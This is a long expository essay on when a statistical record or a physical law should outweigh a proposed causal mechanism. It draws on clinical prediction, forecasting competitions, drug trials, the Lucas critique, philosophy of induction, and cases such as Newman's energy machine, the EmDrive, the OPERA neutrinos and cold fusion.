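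These studies show that experts seldom gain much by considering each case as a whole. That doesn't mean causal knowledge is useless, because the studies compare two ways of combining information. Whoever chose the facts to put into each formula probably had causal reasons for the choice.

Meehl himself described the obvious exception. A formula predicts that a professor will go to the cinema on Friday, as he does almost every week, but a colleague learns that he has just broken his leg. The colleague should ignore the formula, even though broken legs are so rare that the data behind it may not include any.

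But a broken leg is an unusually good reason for overriding a record. Anyone can check whether the leg is broken and see what follows without relying on a disputed theory. Experts think they have found equally good reasons far more often than they have. Robyn Dawes, David Faust and Meehl gave an example in *Clinical Versus Actuarial Judgment* (1989). A rule for detecting progressive brain dysfunction from intelligence tests was right in 83% of new cases, while experienced clinicians with the same test results were right in 58%. Other experienced clinicians who also saw the rule's answers were right in 75%, so they would have done better to follow the rule every time.

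Someone who proposes a new mechanism is usually claiming to know a special fact, like the broken leg, that justifies departing from the statistical prediction. These results are a reason to ask whether other people can verify that fact and would agree on what it implies.

### The outside view and the forecasting competitions

*Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (1993), by Daniel Kahneman and Dan Lovallo, gave the two ways of predicting the names most people now use, the inside view and the outside view. The inside view starts from the causes at work in the particular case. The outside view ignores the details of the case and starts from the record of a reference class, the set of past cases used for comparison.

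Their main example is a team that Kahneman had joined to write a school curriculum. Each member wrote down an estimate of how long the work would take, and the estimates ranged from 18 to 30 months. Then someone asked the team's curriculum expert how similar teams had fared. He said that about 40% had never finished, and that he could think of none that had finished in less than seven years. He also thought this team was slightly worse than average. It finished eight years later. The expert had known about the other teams but had not thought of them when he made his own optimistic estimate.

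The inside view tends to fail in this way because a planner imagines the steps of the plan and leaves out troubles such as illnesses, quarrels and lost funding. Although each is unlikely, there is a good chance that at least one will occur. The record of past projects includes the effects of such troubles without anyone having to list them.

Spyros Makridakis has tested how best to extrapolate from a record in a series of contests called the M competitions. Entrants receive the early part of many time series, such as monthly sales figures, and forecast the part the organisers held back. The first competition, in 1982, used 1,001 series, and the third, in 2000, used 3,003. In both, simple methods did about as well as elaborate statistical models. One simple method, exponential smoothing, forecasts from an average that gives more weight to recent values.

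The later competitions had different results. A combination of exponential smoothing and a neural network won the fourth, held in 2018 on 100,000 time series, with errors almost 10% smaller than those of a simple benchmark. The six entries that relied on machine learning alone all did worse than the benchmark. But machine learning methods took the top places in the fifth, held in 2020. The task was to forecast sales at Walmart, and entrants could use prices and holiday dates as well as past sales. The winner beat the best simple method by more than 20%, but only about 7% of the 5,507 teams beat that method at all.

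So simple methods are no longer the best available, though most people who try to improve on them still fail. The winning programs also learned from past data, so their success doesn't support trusting a proposed mechanism over a record of outcomes. The competitions are weaker evidence about what happens when something new enters the system. The Walmart forecasts covered only the next 28 days, in shops that operated much as before. Predicting a technology years ahead is harder, and forecasters have often misjudged the pace of AI.

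### Plausible mechanisms that killed people

In medicine, trusting a plausible mechanism has led to deaths. Many people have extra heartbeats after a heart attack, and those who have a lot of them are more likely to die suddenly. By the 1980s doctors were widely prescribing drugs that suppressed extra beats, believing this would save lives. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide. The investigators first checked whether a drug suppressed each patient's extra beats, then randomly assigned 1,498 of the patients for whom it did to continue the drug or take a placebo. After an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on a drug had died, compared with 26 of the 743 on a placebo.

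The drugs had done what the theory required, but they more than doubled the death rate. An expert could have studied the theory for years without finding the mistake, because the step that everyone could observe was working. *Exposing the Vanities—and a Qualified Defense—of Mechanistic Reasoning* (Howick, 2011) cites an estimate that drugs of this kind killed more people every year than died in action in the entire Vietnam War.

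Howick gives two reasons why such reasoning fails so often in medicine. The body contains so many interacting mechanisms that researchers rarely identify all the ones a drug will affect. Even a known mechanism can respond unpredictably. One review lists 67 drugs that sometimes worsen the condition they are supposed to treat. *Mechanistic reasoning and the problem of masking* (Wilde, 2021) discusses a related difficulty. Exercise burns calories, which should make people thinner, but it may also increase their appetite. Knowing that exercise burns calories is therefore not enough to predict whether people who exercise more will lose weight, because eating more may cancel the effect.

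Howick would still accept a mechanistic argument if it has no obvious gaps and takes account of how complicated and variable the body is. For example, a large goitre, a swelling of the thyroid gland, can press on the windpipe. Researchers already had strong evidence that radiotherapy shrinks goitres and is generally safe, and a smaller obstruction lets more air through. Howick thinks this was enough to justify the treatment, and a later trial confirmed that patients breathed better. Wilde doubts that Howick's condition is strict enough. He argues that the case for giving older women hormone replacement therapy to protect their hearts also had no obvious gaps, yet it failed.

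The hormone case is also a problem for the view that a long record is enough, because it shows that a record can mislead when people chose for themselves whether to take the treatment. One study had compared 2,656 women who took oestrogen with 3,437 who did not, and found lower mortality among those who took it. Other studies found the same, so the record agreed with the proposed mechanism. Then a large randomised trial, published in 2002, found more heart disease, strokes and breast cancer among women on the treatment. The earlier studies had already shown that women who did not take hormones were also more likely to be murdered. Hormones don't prevent murder, so the two groups must have differed in other ways.

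### When arguments stop being evidence

The psychiatrist Scott Alexander takes distrust of good stories further in his essay *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*. He describes reading Immanuel Velikovsky, who rewrote ancient history to fit his theory of cosmic catastrophes, and finding him completely convincing. He then found the rebuttals just as convincing, and the same thing happened through several rounds of replies. He concluded that in this field a skilled writer could persuade him of almost anything. If someone finds false arguments as convincing as true ones, he reasoned, that person can't judge whether an argument is true by how convincing it seems, and should keep the view they started with.

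In terms of Bayes' theorem, Alexander's likelihood ratio for arguments about ancient history was 1, so hearing such an argument didn't change his odds. Someone without training who looks at the inventor's drawings is in the same position. His inability to judge them gives him no reason to think that the machine will fail, but it lets him rely on the record of such machines without feeling obliged to answer the inventor. A trained engineer has less excuse for doing this, because she can tell some of the bad designs from the good ones. Alexander accepts that someone has to take arguments seriously, or nobody would ever correct a mistaken consensus.

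### Rules that are right 99.9% of the time

Alexander also wrote the best-known objection to relying on a record, in *Heuristics That Almost Always Work*. He imagines a guard at a pillow shop who occasionally hears a noise. Each time he checks, it is the wind, so he stops checking. He is now right 99.9% of the time, but a rock with "there are no robbers" written on it would be right just as often. He would say "wind" whether or not there were robbers, so his answer is not evidence either way.

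If several experts all secretly follow such a rule, someone who consults them may mistake their agreement for independent confirmation. She might begin 99.9% sure that there is no danger and end up 99.999% sure without having learned anything. The rule can also drive out people who do examine the evidence. Alexander describes an island whose volcano has a 1 in 1,000 chance of erupting each year, which gives about a 39% chance of at least one eruption in five hundred years. An adviser who always says that it will not erupt has a 95% chance of getting through a fifty-year career without a mistake, while an honest colleague will raise several false alarms. If the queen promotes advisers with clean records, she will soon have none left who examine the volcano.

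Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Rock is Strong*, replies that rules of this kind are more useful than Alexander allows, and usually less accurate. A guard who knows that noises are nearly always the wind can still respond when he hears breaking glass. Without that knowledge he might treat every gust as a burglary. Mowshowitz also doubts the figure of 99.9%. He grants that a rock with "your perpetual motion machine does not work" written on it would never be wrong. But a rule against every idea that sounds ridiculous also covers possible treatments for Covid, which break no law of physics. He doubts that the rule would be right even 98% of the time there, so grouping it with the rule about perpetual motion makes it look more reliable than it is.

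Mowshowitz also argues that checking has drawbacks. One of Alexander's characters is a doctor who tells every patient to take two aspirin and wait. Mowshowitz works out that over forty years she might see 160,000 patients and miss two treatable cancers. If she had examined everyone thoroughly, she would have sent many healthy people for unnecessary tests and treatment. Similarly, if only 2% of hurricane warnings prove correct, it may be sensible to let the ships sail. On the other hand, a former lifeguard who commented on the essay estimated that the chance of finding someone drowning at any one check of the pool was about 1 in 100,000. A lifeguard should still look, for the same reason that people check a smoke alarm.

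Alexander is right that a clean record is little evidence of how well someone would recognise an exception, but as Mowshowitz points out, that alone does not make checking worthwhile. In the volcano example, Mowshowitz blames the queen, because she punished false alarms and so ended up with advisers who avoided raising them. He suggests that she set up three separate departments and punish any one that misses a warning sign the other two report.

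### Which record?

Anyone who relies on a record has to choose which one, because a single case always belongs to many reference classes. In the 1940s the psychologist Gordon Allport complained that if 80% of delinquents from broken homes reoffend, it does not follow that a particular delinquent from a broken home has an 80% chance of reoffending. He may also have a steady job or a brother in prison, and delinquents in each of those classes may reoffend at a different rate.

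The philosopher Hans Reichenbach recommended judging a case by the narrowest class for which there are reliable statistics. But a narrower class contains fewer cases, and there is usually more than one way to narrow it. After the hormone trial, some researchers argued that the treatment protected the hearts of women in their fifties, and that the trial had not shown this because so many of its participants were over 60. A woman of 52 could use the result for all participants or only the results for women her age. To choose well, she needs some idea of the mechanism, because she has to judge whether age changes what oestrogen does to the arteries.

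The same problem affects the record of economic growth. In 150 annual figures for the United States, growth has never exploded. The economist Robin Hanson looks at the whole of human history, in which growth became many times faster after farming began and again after industry did. Both records are accurate, but their length doesn't show which is the better guide to a new technology. That depends on what made growth speed up before and whether the new technology would do the same.

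## The view that a regularity is only as strong as its causes

American growth has stayed near 2% a year because of how Americans have worked, studied, invested and invented. If something changed those activities enough, past figures would be a poor guide to later growth. Some economists and philosophers conclude that a pattern can't be used to rule out a mechanism that would change the pattern's causes. Doing so assumes that the causes will stay the same, which the mechanism's proponent denies.

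Economists call this argument the Lucas critique, after Robert Lucas, who set it out in 1976. His best-known example is the relation between inflation and unemployment.

### A pattern that policy can destroy

In 1958 the economist A. W. Phillips published a study of almost a century of British data, in which wages rose faster when unemployment was low. Two years later Paul Samuelson and Robert Solow drew a similar curve for American prices. In its simplest form the fitted relation, now called the Phillips curve, is a straight line:

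π = a − b × u

Here π is the inflation rate, u is the unemployment rate, and a and b are numbers estimated from past data. From the line, it looks as if a government can get lower unemployment by accepting a steady amount of extra inflation.

In the late 1960s Edmund Phelps and Milton Friedman objected that workers and firms care about what money will buy. If everyone expects prices to rise by 4%, a wage offer that is 4% higher gives nobody a reason to work more. Only unexpected inflation can have that effect. With expected inflation πᵉ added, the relation becomes

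π = πᵉ − b × (u − u*)

where u* is the unemployment rate at which inflation turns out as people expected, often called the natural rate. As long as πᵉ stays constant, this is the same straight line as before, so an economist who has data only from such a period cannot tell the two equations apart.

In an invented example, b is 1, the natural rate is 5%, and people have long expected 2% inflation. The past data then lie on the line π = 7 − u. A government decides to hold unemployment at 3%, for which the line predicts 4% inflation. Suppose people expect each year's inflation to equal the previous year's.

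| Year | Unemployment | Expected inflation | Inflation on the fitted line | Actual inflation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the policy | 5% | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| 1 | 3% | 2% | 4% | 4% |
| 2 | 3% | 4% | 4% | 6% |
| 3 | 3% | 6% | 4% | 8% |
| 4 | 3% | 8% | 4% | 10% |

The fitted line is exactly right in the first year, which might encourage the government to carry on. By the fourth year, inflation is two and a half times the forecast. If the government then settles for 10% inflation a year, unemployment goes back to 5%, so the country has higher inflation and no lasting gain in jobs. Getting inflation back down to 2% would take, for example, four years of 7% unemployment.

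In *Econometric Policy Evaluation*, Lucas showed how a trade-off of this kind could arise among people who make no systematic mistakes. Each seller sees the price of her own goods but not the general price level. If her price rises, perhaps customers want more of her goods, and she should produce more. Or perhaps all prices are rising, and she should not. She judges how likely each explanation is from how much the two kinds of price have varied in the past. Averaged over all sellers, output then differs from its trend by

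θ × β × (p − p̄), where θ = τ² / (σ² + τ²)

In this formula, p is the log of the general price level, p̄ is the value sellers expected, and β measures how strongly they respond to what they take to be a real rise in their own price. τ² is the variance of prices between markets, and σ² is the variance of the general price level around its expected value.

If average inflation stays the same for years, an econometrician will find that output is higher whenever inflation is higher. But a permanent rise in inflation raises p̄ along with p, so output does not change. Erratic policy also weakens the relation. If σ² equals τ², θ is 1/2, but if σ² grows to nine times τ², θ falls to 1/10, because sellers learn that a higher price usually reflects inflation.

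Lucas found the same problem in estimates of how much a tax credit for new equipment increases investment. Firms that expect the credit to last have no reason to hurry, but firms that expect it to end next year will buy now. With his figures for interest and depreciation, a temporary credit increases the amount of equipment firms want by about seven times as much as a lasting one does.

Robert Lucas accepted that the large economic models of his day forecast well a few months ahead. But he noted that forecasters achieved this by ignoring data from before 1947, repeatedly re-estimating their equations, and shifting the constant in an equation after a run of errors in one direction. These practices keep forecasts accurate while the underlying relation drifts slowly. They don't show what would happen under a policy that nobody has tried, so a good forecasting record is poor evidence that a pattern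 would survive an attempt to exploit it.

The United States in the 1960s and 1970s looked much like the invented example. Between 1961 and 1969, unemployment fell from 6.7% to 3.5% and inflation rose from about 1% to about 5.5%, as the curve implied. In 1975 unemployment was 8.5%. The earlier pattern implied almost no inflation at that rate, but prices rose by about 9%. Lucas wrote that the fitted curves had roughly predicted the start of the inflation but not the later shift in the curve.

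Phelps and Friedman had predicted such a shift, which supports their explanation. However, the price of oil also roughly quadrupled in 1973 and 1974, which would have raised both inflation and unemployment whatever people expected. The 1970s are therefore stronger evidence that the fixed line was wrong than that changed expectations were the main reason. Economists had already begun to modify the line. They first added other variables to explain its shifts and later added expected inflation (Humphrey, 1986, *From Trade-offs to Policy Ineffectiveness*).

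### Degrees of invariance

Many useful regularities, including the Phillips curve, lie somewhere between laws of nature and pure accidents. Woodward (2000), in *Explanation and Invariance in the Special Sciences*, ranks them by what would happen if someone intervened. An intervention changes one variable in a way that can affect a second variable only through the first. Woodward calls a relation invariant if it continues to hold under at least some interventions on its variables, though the range of changes it can withstand may be wide or narrow. A falling barometer, for instance, reliably signals a storm, but holding the needle at "low" doesn't cause one. The relation between the reading and the storm fails under intervention, so it isn't invariant.

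Woodward takes an example from the economist Trygve Haavelmo, who wrote in 1944 about a man testing a car on a flat, dry road. The man could measure very accurately how the car's top speed depends on the position of the accelerator pedal, and use the result to drive. But the relation would fail on a hill, in a headwind or with dirty spark plugs. The laws of thermodynamics, which also govern the engine, would hold there too. The laws have the wider range because any change that upset them would also upset the pedal relation, but not the other way round.

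The Carnot limit belongs near the top of this scale. If the colder body is cooled from 300 K to 200 K, the most work an engine can produce from 1,000 joules of heat supplied at 600 K rises from 500 to 667 joules, as the formula predicts, whatever the engine's design. The Phillips curve ranks much lower because it can hold through ordinary swings in demand but not through a lasting change in average inflation. Woodward's definition covers only relations between changes, so it excludes bare prohibitions, such as the rule that nothing accelerates past the speed of light, even though nothing can break that rule.

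The 2% growth rate and the trend in transistor numbers are harder to rank, because one of the variables in each is the date, which nobody can intervene on. Chips improve because engineers work on them, and the date only tracks that work, as a barometer tracks the weather. Such a trend can still survive large changes in its surroundings. The growth rate probably ranks above the transistor trend, because it has persisted while whole industries replaced one another, whereas the transistor trend depends on a single industry. A scaling law has an advantage over both, since researchers can use more computing power and see whether the model's error falls as predicted, though success is little evidence about a different kind of model.

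These rankings involve some judgement. The comparison is clear only when one range of changes contains the other, as in Haavelmo's example. Otherwise, Woodward says, it depends on which changes a given science considers most important, based on what has proved stable in that science before.

### Arrangements that must stay intact

The philosopher Nancy Cartwright argues that some regularities are fragile because most of the laws people use hold only under a particular arrangement of parts, which she calls a nomological machine. Pressing the lever on a toilet makes it flush because someone has connected the lever, a valve and a tank of water in the right way. The planets obey Kepler's laws because of how the solar system is arranged. *Mechanisms, ceteris paribus laws and covering-law explanation* (Cartwright, Pemberton and Wieten, 2018) describes the Phillips curve as the product of such a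 machine, made up of people with certain expectations. If Lucas is right, a government that tries to use the curve breaks the machine that produces it.

Cartwright and her co-authors argue that people can rely on a regularity without understanding its causes, even if it is only as strong as those causes. Gardeners plant acorns and get oaks without knowing how an acorn works. They recognise an acorn by its look, which Cartwright and her co-authors call a marker, and they also know cautions, such as not to plant one that still floats after a day in water. Similarly, an economist can rely on the 2% growth rate without a complete theory of growth, but she should have some idea of what would show that the economy no longer works as it did.

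An investigator will never have a complete list of the conditions a regularity depends on. Strevens (2012), in *Ceteris Paribus Hedges*, points out that a mechanism may lack something it needs to start, something outside may interfere with it, or another process may undo its effect. Printing money usually causes inflation, for example, but not if people hide the new notes in their mattresses. Scientists often state such generalisations without being able to specify all their conditions.

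A more basic objection is that an appeal to causes itself relies on regularities. Leuridan (2010) argues in *Can Mechanisms Really Replace Laws of Nature?* that every mechanism of this kind depends on stable regularities in its parts. The toilet works only because floats regularly rise with the water. He adds that some regularities may have no underlying mechanism. If so, someone who appeals to causes has to show that the regularities she relies on are more dependable than the one she wants to set aside. A constraint, in Lange's sense, also does not depend on any arrangement staying intact, so an inventor cannot escape the conservation of energy by building something new.

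### Facts that license an inference

*A Material Theory of Induction* (Norton, 2003) applies a similar idea to all reasoning from past cases to new ones. It compares inferring that all samples of the element bismuth melt at 271°C because some do with inferring that all samples of wax melt at 91°C because some do. The two inferences have the same form, but only the first is safe. If ten samples of each have agreed, Laplace's rule of succession gives both a 1 in 12 chance that the next will differ. Chemists can be much more confident than that about bismuth because they know that samples of an element generally have the same physical properties. "Wax" is a name for various mixtures, which can melt at different temperatures.

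Norton concludes that every inference gets its justification from some fact about its subject, and that no universal rule can replace such facts. His slogan is "All induction is local." Someone who wants to know how far to trust a regularity should therefore investigate the facts that support it, instead of only collecting more instances.

The same applies to drawing a curve through data. *Applications of small-e empiricism* (Norton, 2026) argues that the points alone do not show which curve to draw, or whether to draw one at all. A physicist starts with a straight line for the pressure and density of a gas because she already expects them to be roughly proportional, and with repeating waves for the tides because she knows that tides recur. An analyst who extends an exponential trend needs a similar reason to think that the process will keep multiplying, and a close fit to past data does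 not provide one.

Norton's theory does not settle every disagreement about induction. *The Facts of the Matter* (2022), a reply to his original paper, argues that the main disputes about induction concern its proper standards and aims. Two people could agree on every fact about growth and still differ over how much evidence is enough. People also know the supporting facts only through earlier experience. Norton accepts this and argues that findings in a mature science support one another in a harmless way. That is plausible for the uniformity of bismuth, which chemists have checked against much other chemistry. The facts that would support a growth forecast are much less secure.

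### Predictions without numbers

Someone may know enough about a pattern's causes to see that it will break, but not enough to say what will replace it. Yudkowsky calls this the "weak inside view" in an essay of that title from his 2008 debate with Hanson. He accepts that detailed causal models often produce inaccurate numbers, but he thinks a person who notices a very large change in the causes can still predict the direction of the result.

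Yudkowsky's main illustration is the number of transistors on a chip, which for a long time doubled about every eighteen months. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), he asks what would happen if the engineers could do a year's thinking in 31 seconds. Nobody knows how hard the next chips would be to design, so nobody can calculate the new doubling time, but it would be strange to expect it to stay at eighteen months.

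The method is best at showing that something cannot work. An engineer may not know how many times an inventor's wheel will turn, since that depends on the bearings and the air, but she knows it will stop. Similarly, Phelps and Friedman could not have forecast the inflation rate of 1975, but they could say that no government could permanently hold unemployment below its natural rate by accepting steady inflation.

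Showing that a plan will work is harder than showing that it will fail, because one unmet condition is enough to make it fail. The doctors who prescribed encainide and flecainide predicted only the direction of the effect, that fewer extra heartbeats would mean fewer deaths, and they were wrong. Yudkowsky's claim about the fast engineers needs similar care because, as he acknowledges, chipmaking also depends on experiments and machinery that might not speed up along with the thinking. His argument gives a good reason to doubt the eighteen-month figure, but a weaker reason to expect any particular acceleration.

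### Evidence that the causes have changed

The main difficulty for this view is that anyone can claim the causes have changed, and if the claim alone were enough, no regularity could count against any mechanism. The inventor says his machine uses a new force. In the 1990s, investors said the old rules did not apply to internet companies. In a passage that Yudkowsky quotes in *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter*, Hanson warns that people usually justify ignoring the record by calling their own case exceptional. He also complains that it is "way too easy" to invent new mechanisms and concepts, and wants them to prove useful on familiar cases before anyone applies them to remote ones.

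Lucas named the cause that would change, people's expectations about prices, and explained how the policy would change it. His equations also accounted for the old record, since they implied a stable trade-off as long as average inflation stayed the same. An explanation that predicts a break but cannot explain the earlier regularity should count for little. His account had also passed a test on familiar cases, an earlier comparison of 18 countries. He found that, as his formula for θ implies, extra spending raised output much less in Argentina and Paraguay, where total spending was far more erratic.

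Evidence of the change that does not depend on the predicted break also helps. For expectations, this might come from surveys or from wage contracts that include automatic rises for inflation. Even a real change may leave a particular pattern intact. In October 1979 the US Federal Reserve changed its policy to bring inflation down. In *The Lucas Critique and the Volcker Deflation*, Blanchard worked out how this should have altered two relations and then checked them. The relation between short-term and long-term interest rates changed substantially. He found little sign of a direct effect on the Phillips curve until at least 1982, so an economist who had discarded both relations in 1979 would have discarded the Phillips curve too early.

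Before setting a regularity aside, it is reasonable to ask for a named cause, an account that also fits the past, independent evidence that the cause has changed or will change, and reason to think the change is large enough to matter. How strong this evidence must be depends on how often such claims prove true. Suppose that people allege twenty false changes in the causes of growth for every real one, and that a real change leads to an explosion of growth half the time. Based on the record of 150 years alone, the chance of an explosion next year is 1 in 152, or about 0.7%. Once someone alleges a change, it rises to about 3%. If the claim then passes a check that 80% of real changes and 10% of false ones would pass, it rises to about 15%. These figures are invented, but they show how evidence of a change can make a mechanism well worth examining even if it remains improbable.

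The starting probability of free energy would be much lower for a machine that uses a new force, because the conservation of energy has already held for one such force, which causes beta decay. So an inventor who proves that his force is real has not yet given the engineer a reason to expect free energy from it.

Even strong evidence of a change only removes a reason for dismissing the proposed mechanism. The proponent still has to give reasons for believing that it works. Lucas thought that if a government changed its policy without announcing a rule, economists could not reliably predict the results at all, because they would not know what people had come to expect. So someone may have good grounds for abandoning the old curve without having anything to replace it.

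## Dismissals from physical law that held and dismissals that failed

Inventors whose machines seem to break a law of physics often argue that the law does not exclude their machine because critics have left something out, and sometimes they are right. They rarely argue that the law itself is false. Seven well-known cases show how such disputes turn out. They do not show how often dismissals fail, because people mainly remember dismissals that were controversial or turned out to be wrong, and nobody has counted the designs that engineers have correctly rejected.

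### Joseph Newman's energy machine

In 1980 Joseph Newman, an inventor from Mississippi, applied for a patent on a machine that he said produced more energy than it used. Batteries powered a heavy magnet that turned inside or beside a huge coil of copper wire, up to 55 miles long in one model. Newman believed that matter consists of spinning "gyroscopic particles" and that his machine released some of their energy, in accordance with Einstein's E = mc². If he was right, energy was conserved and his critics had overlooked a source of it in the machine.

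The Patent Office's appeal board called Newman's machine impossible under the laws of thermodynamics. Newman had shown the board a working model, but the board's decision does not mention this, according to the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit in *Newman v. Quigg* (1989). Newman sued, and the judge asked William Schuyler, a former Commissioner of Patents, to assess the evidence. Newman had reports from universities and elsewhere on tests in which more electrical energy seemed to come out than went in. A NASA physicist who had volunteered to help the Patent Office had also come to support Newman, according to Kramer's *In Re Newman* (1988). But the Office had an affidavit from an employee of the National Bureau of Standards, the government's measurement laboratory, who called the result "impossible" without having seen or tested the machine.

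Schuyler doubted Newman's theory, but he called the evidence that the machine worked "overwhelming" and found no factual evidence against it. He was willing to give the tests more weight than the laws of thermodynamics. But the tests might all have been wrong in the same way, because they all measured the same unusual kind of current.

The judge rejected Schuyler's conclusion and eventually ordered Newman to hand over a machine for the Bureau to test. An appeals court let the tests go ahead but forbade the Bureau to take the machine apart without Newman's consent, since the question was whether it worked, not why. Hebner, Stenbakken and Hillhouse ignored the theory and measured the power flowing from a pack of 116 nine-volt batteries into the machine and from the machine into a resistor (*Report of Tests on Joseph Newman's Device*, 1986). The current came in short pulses with peaks up to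 ten times its effective average, which many ordinary instruments misread, so they measured both input and output in at least two nearly independent ways.

In all 77 measurements, less power came out than went in. *Newman v. Quigg* (U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, 1988) records efficiencies between 27% and 77%. The Bureau did not need to look inside the machine, because a hidden battery could only have raised the output. If the output had exceeded the input, someone would have had to open it before believing the result.

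Newman's side objected that the Bureau had filtered out sharp spikes of current, which one of his witnesses thought might be recharging the batteries. But the filter lowered the measured input by about 3%, which made the machine seem more efficient. The Bureau did not test the witnesses' reports that exhausted batteries recovered after being connected to Newman's motor for a while. Dry batteries recover a little when they rest, and Newman had not applied for a patent on extending battery life. He had refused to say where the Bureau should measure the output, and neither he nor his representatives attended the tests, although he had insisted on the right to do so. He lost in court in 1988 and on appeal in 1989.

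The Irish company Steorn later made a similar claim for a magnetic motor. According to NeuroLogica Blog's *Steorn Still At It* (2009), the company blamed a bad ball bearing when a demonstration failed in 2007, and an independent jury of scientists later rejected the technology. The motor ran on a battery, and a generator returned some of the energy to the battery, so the fact that the motor spun did not support the claim.

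### The EmDrive

A rocket moves forward by throwing propellant backward. In about 2002 the British engineer Roger Shawyer announced an engine, the EmDrive, that needed no propellant. It is a closed copper cavity, wider at one end, with microwaves bouncing around inside. Shawyer said the microwaves pushed harder on one end than on the other. But if nothing leaves the cavity, conservation of momentum requires all the pushes on its walls to cancel. *In a comprehensive new test, the EmDrive fails to generate any thrust* (2021) points out that almost every test of physics also tests this law.

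The drive would also break the conservation of energy. An engine that pushes with force F at speed v does work at the rate F × v. If it draws constant power P and its thrust does not fall as it speeds up, it gains energy faster than it uses it once

v > P / F

For the thrust that NASA researchers reported in 2016, 1.2 millinewtons per kilowatt, this speed, P/F, is about 830 km per second. A torch propelled by its own beam produces only 0.0033 millinewtons per kilowatt, so its P/F is exactly the speed of light, which it can never reach. The problem therefore arises only for a drive that produces more thrust per kilowatt than a beam of light.

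White, March and colleagues at NASA put a cavity on a sensitive pendulum in a vacuum chamber and ran it at 40, 60 and 80 watts, pointing it first one way and then the other. In *Measurement of Impulsive Thrust from a Closed Radio Frequency Cavity in Vacuum*, they reported a thrust of less than 0.12 millinewtons in both directions. When they pointed the cavity along the pendulum's arm, so that a thrust could not turn the arm, they saw only a slow drift from heating. They proposed that the drive pushes against quantum fluctuations in empty space, which would carry off the missing momentum. As with Newman's particles, the conservation law would still hold, but the critics would have applied it to a system that left something out.

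The weak point was heat, because the equipment expanded as it warmed up and moved the pendulum in the same direction as the supposed thrust, by slightly more. White and colleagues separated the two by assuming that thrust appears suddenly and heating gradually, and they admitted that only a different apparatus could definitively rule out heat. In a review for the website Centauri Dreams, Millis, Hathaway and colleagues found that the pendulum's total movement was about as large when the cavity pointed along the arm as when it pointed sideways. The average thrust was also no greater at 80 watts than at 60. But the pendulum moved about twice as fast in the sideways tests, so they could not exclude a new effect. They noted that fourteen years of quick, cheap tests had settled nothing and asked for a thorough one.

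One of the reviewers, Martin Tajmar of Dresden University of Technology, carried out such a test. His team copied NASA's drive and at first saw a similar force, but it disappeared when they suspended the same drive differently. Tajmar told a German website, as quoted by New Atlas, that heat from the drive had warped its fastenings and shifted the balance's zero point. In the final tests, an onboard battery powered the drive so that no cables could disturb it. *High-Accuracy Thrust Measurements of the EMDrive and Elimination of False-Positive Effects* (2021) reports no thrust and puts any remaining force below that of a beam of light with the same power. NASA's figure is about 360 times that limit.

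The Debrief reports that Shawyer objected to the Dresden team's designs, but Tajmar stood by the results, which he said had taken four years of hard work. A physicist who dismissed the EmDrive in 2016 because of momentum conservation was right, even without knowing how the device was fastened. She could say only that there was a mistake somewhere, and researchers needed better equipment to find it.

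### Neutrinos that seemed to outrun light

In September 2011 physicists working on OPERA, a detector under the Gran Sasso mountain in Italy, reported that neutrinos from CERN, 730 km away, were arriving about 58 billionths of a second sooner than light would, a lead of about 17 metres. According to the theory of relativity, neutrinos should not travel faster than light. The collaboration had recorded more than 15,000 neutrinos, and the effect was at least five times its stated uncertainty.

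Most physicists expected to find an error in OPERA's report of faster-than-light neutrinos. Besides citing relativity, they worked out what else would be true if the report were correct. In 1987 astronomers had detected neutrinos from an exploding star about 168,000 light years away. If those neutrinos had been faster than light by the same proportion, they would have arrived four years before the light, but they arrived only hours before it. A defender could reply that OPERA's neutrinos had over a thousand times as much energy, which might make them faster.

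Andrew Cohen and Sheldon Glashow argued that, at OPERA's own energies, neutrinos travelling faster than light should lose energy on the way by producing pairs of electrons and positrons. A search for such pairs at ICARUS, a second detector in the same beam, found none. If their calculation was right, any excess speed had to be about a thousand times smaller than OPERA's figure.

CERN then sent the neutrinos in very short bursts, so that physicists could time each one separately. *Measurement of the neutrino velocity with the ICARUS detector at the CNGS* (Antonello, Aprili and colleagues, 2012) reported on seven neutrinos, which on average arrived within 0.3 billionths of a second of the time expected for light, with an uncertainty of about 10 billionths. The OPERA team found that a fibre-optic cable was not fully plugged in, which delayed the signal to the detector's clock and made the neutrinos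 seem early. A second fault, in the clock itself, had partly offset this error. After correction for both faults, *Measurement of the neutrino velocity with the OPERA detector in the CNGS* (Adam, Agafonova and colleagues, 2011) gives a difference of 6.5 billionths of a second from light's expected arrival time, which is within the uncertainty.

OPERA's 15,000 neutrinos had reduced the random error, but the same faulty timing system had timed all of them, so collecting more would not have helped. Seven neutrinos timed separately by another detector were better evidence. Many physicists were nearly certain that OPERA's result was wrong but still wanted the new measurement, which needed only about two weeks of beam time on existing equipment.

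### Cold fusion

On 23 March 1989 the chemists Martin Fleischmann and Stanley Pons announced at the University of Utah that they had produced nuclear fusion in a jar. They passed a current through heavy water, which contains deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen. The deuterium entered a palladium rod, and the jar seemed to give off more heat than they could explain by chemistry.

Fleischmann and Pons's claim of cold fusion was consistent with conservation of energy, since deuterium contains an enormous amount of nuclear energy. The objection was that they detected far too few neutrons. When two deuterium nuclei fuse, they produce a neutron about half the time, and a proton and a tritium nucleus nearly all the rest of the time. The two reactions release 3.65 MeV on average, or 5.8 × 10⁻¹³ joules. One watt of heat would therefore need about 1.7 trillion fusions a second, which would release about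 850 billion neutrons, enough to kill the experimenters. Fleischmann and Pons reported about 40,000 neutrons a second, and that measurement was probably an artefact.

Fleischmann and Pons knew that they had detected far too few neutrons to account for the heat they reported from cold fusion, and they suggested that an unknown nuclear process was producing most of it. John Huizenga, who co-chaired the US Department of Energy's review, replied that their explanation required three miracles. The nuclei had to overcome their electrical repulsion at room temperature, fuse without producing the usual neutrons, and, if they formed ordinary helium instead, do so without the gamma rays that normally accompany it.

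This is a weaker kind of objection than the one against Newman's machine. Physicists had measured how deuterium fuses in beams and hot gases, and they assumed it would fuse the same way inside a metal. They had good theoretical reasons, because the motions of electrons in a metal involve far less energy than nuclear reactions, but no law as general as the conservation of energy required it. They also examined the claim before dismissing it. Laboratories around the world tried to reproduce it within weeks, and most saw nothing. A group at Caltech showed that uneven temperatures in an unstirred liquid could look like extra heat. The Energy Department's panel found the evidence unpersuasive in November 1989 but still favoured modest funding for well-designed experiments.

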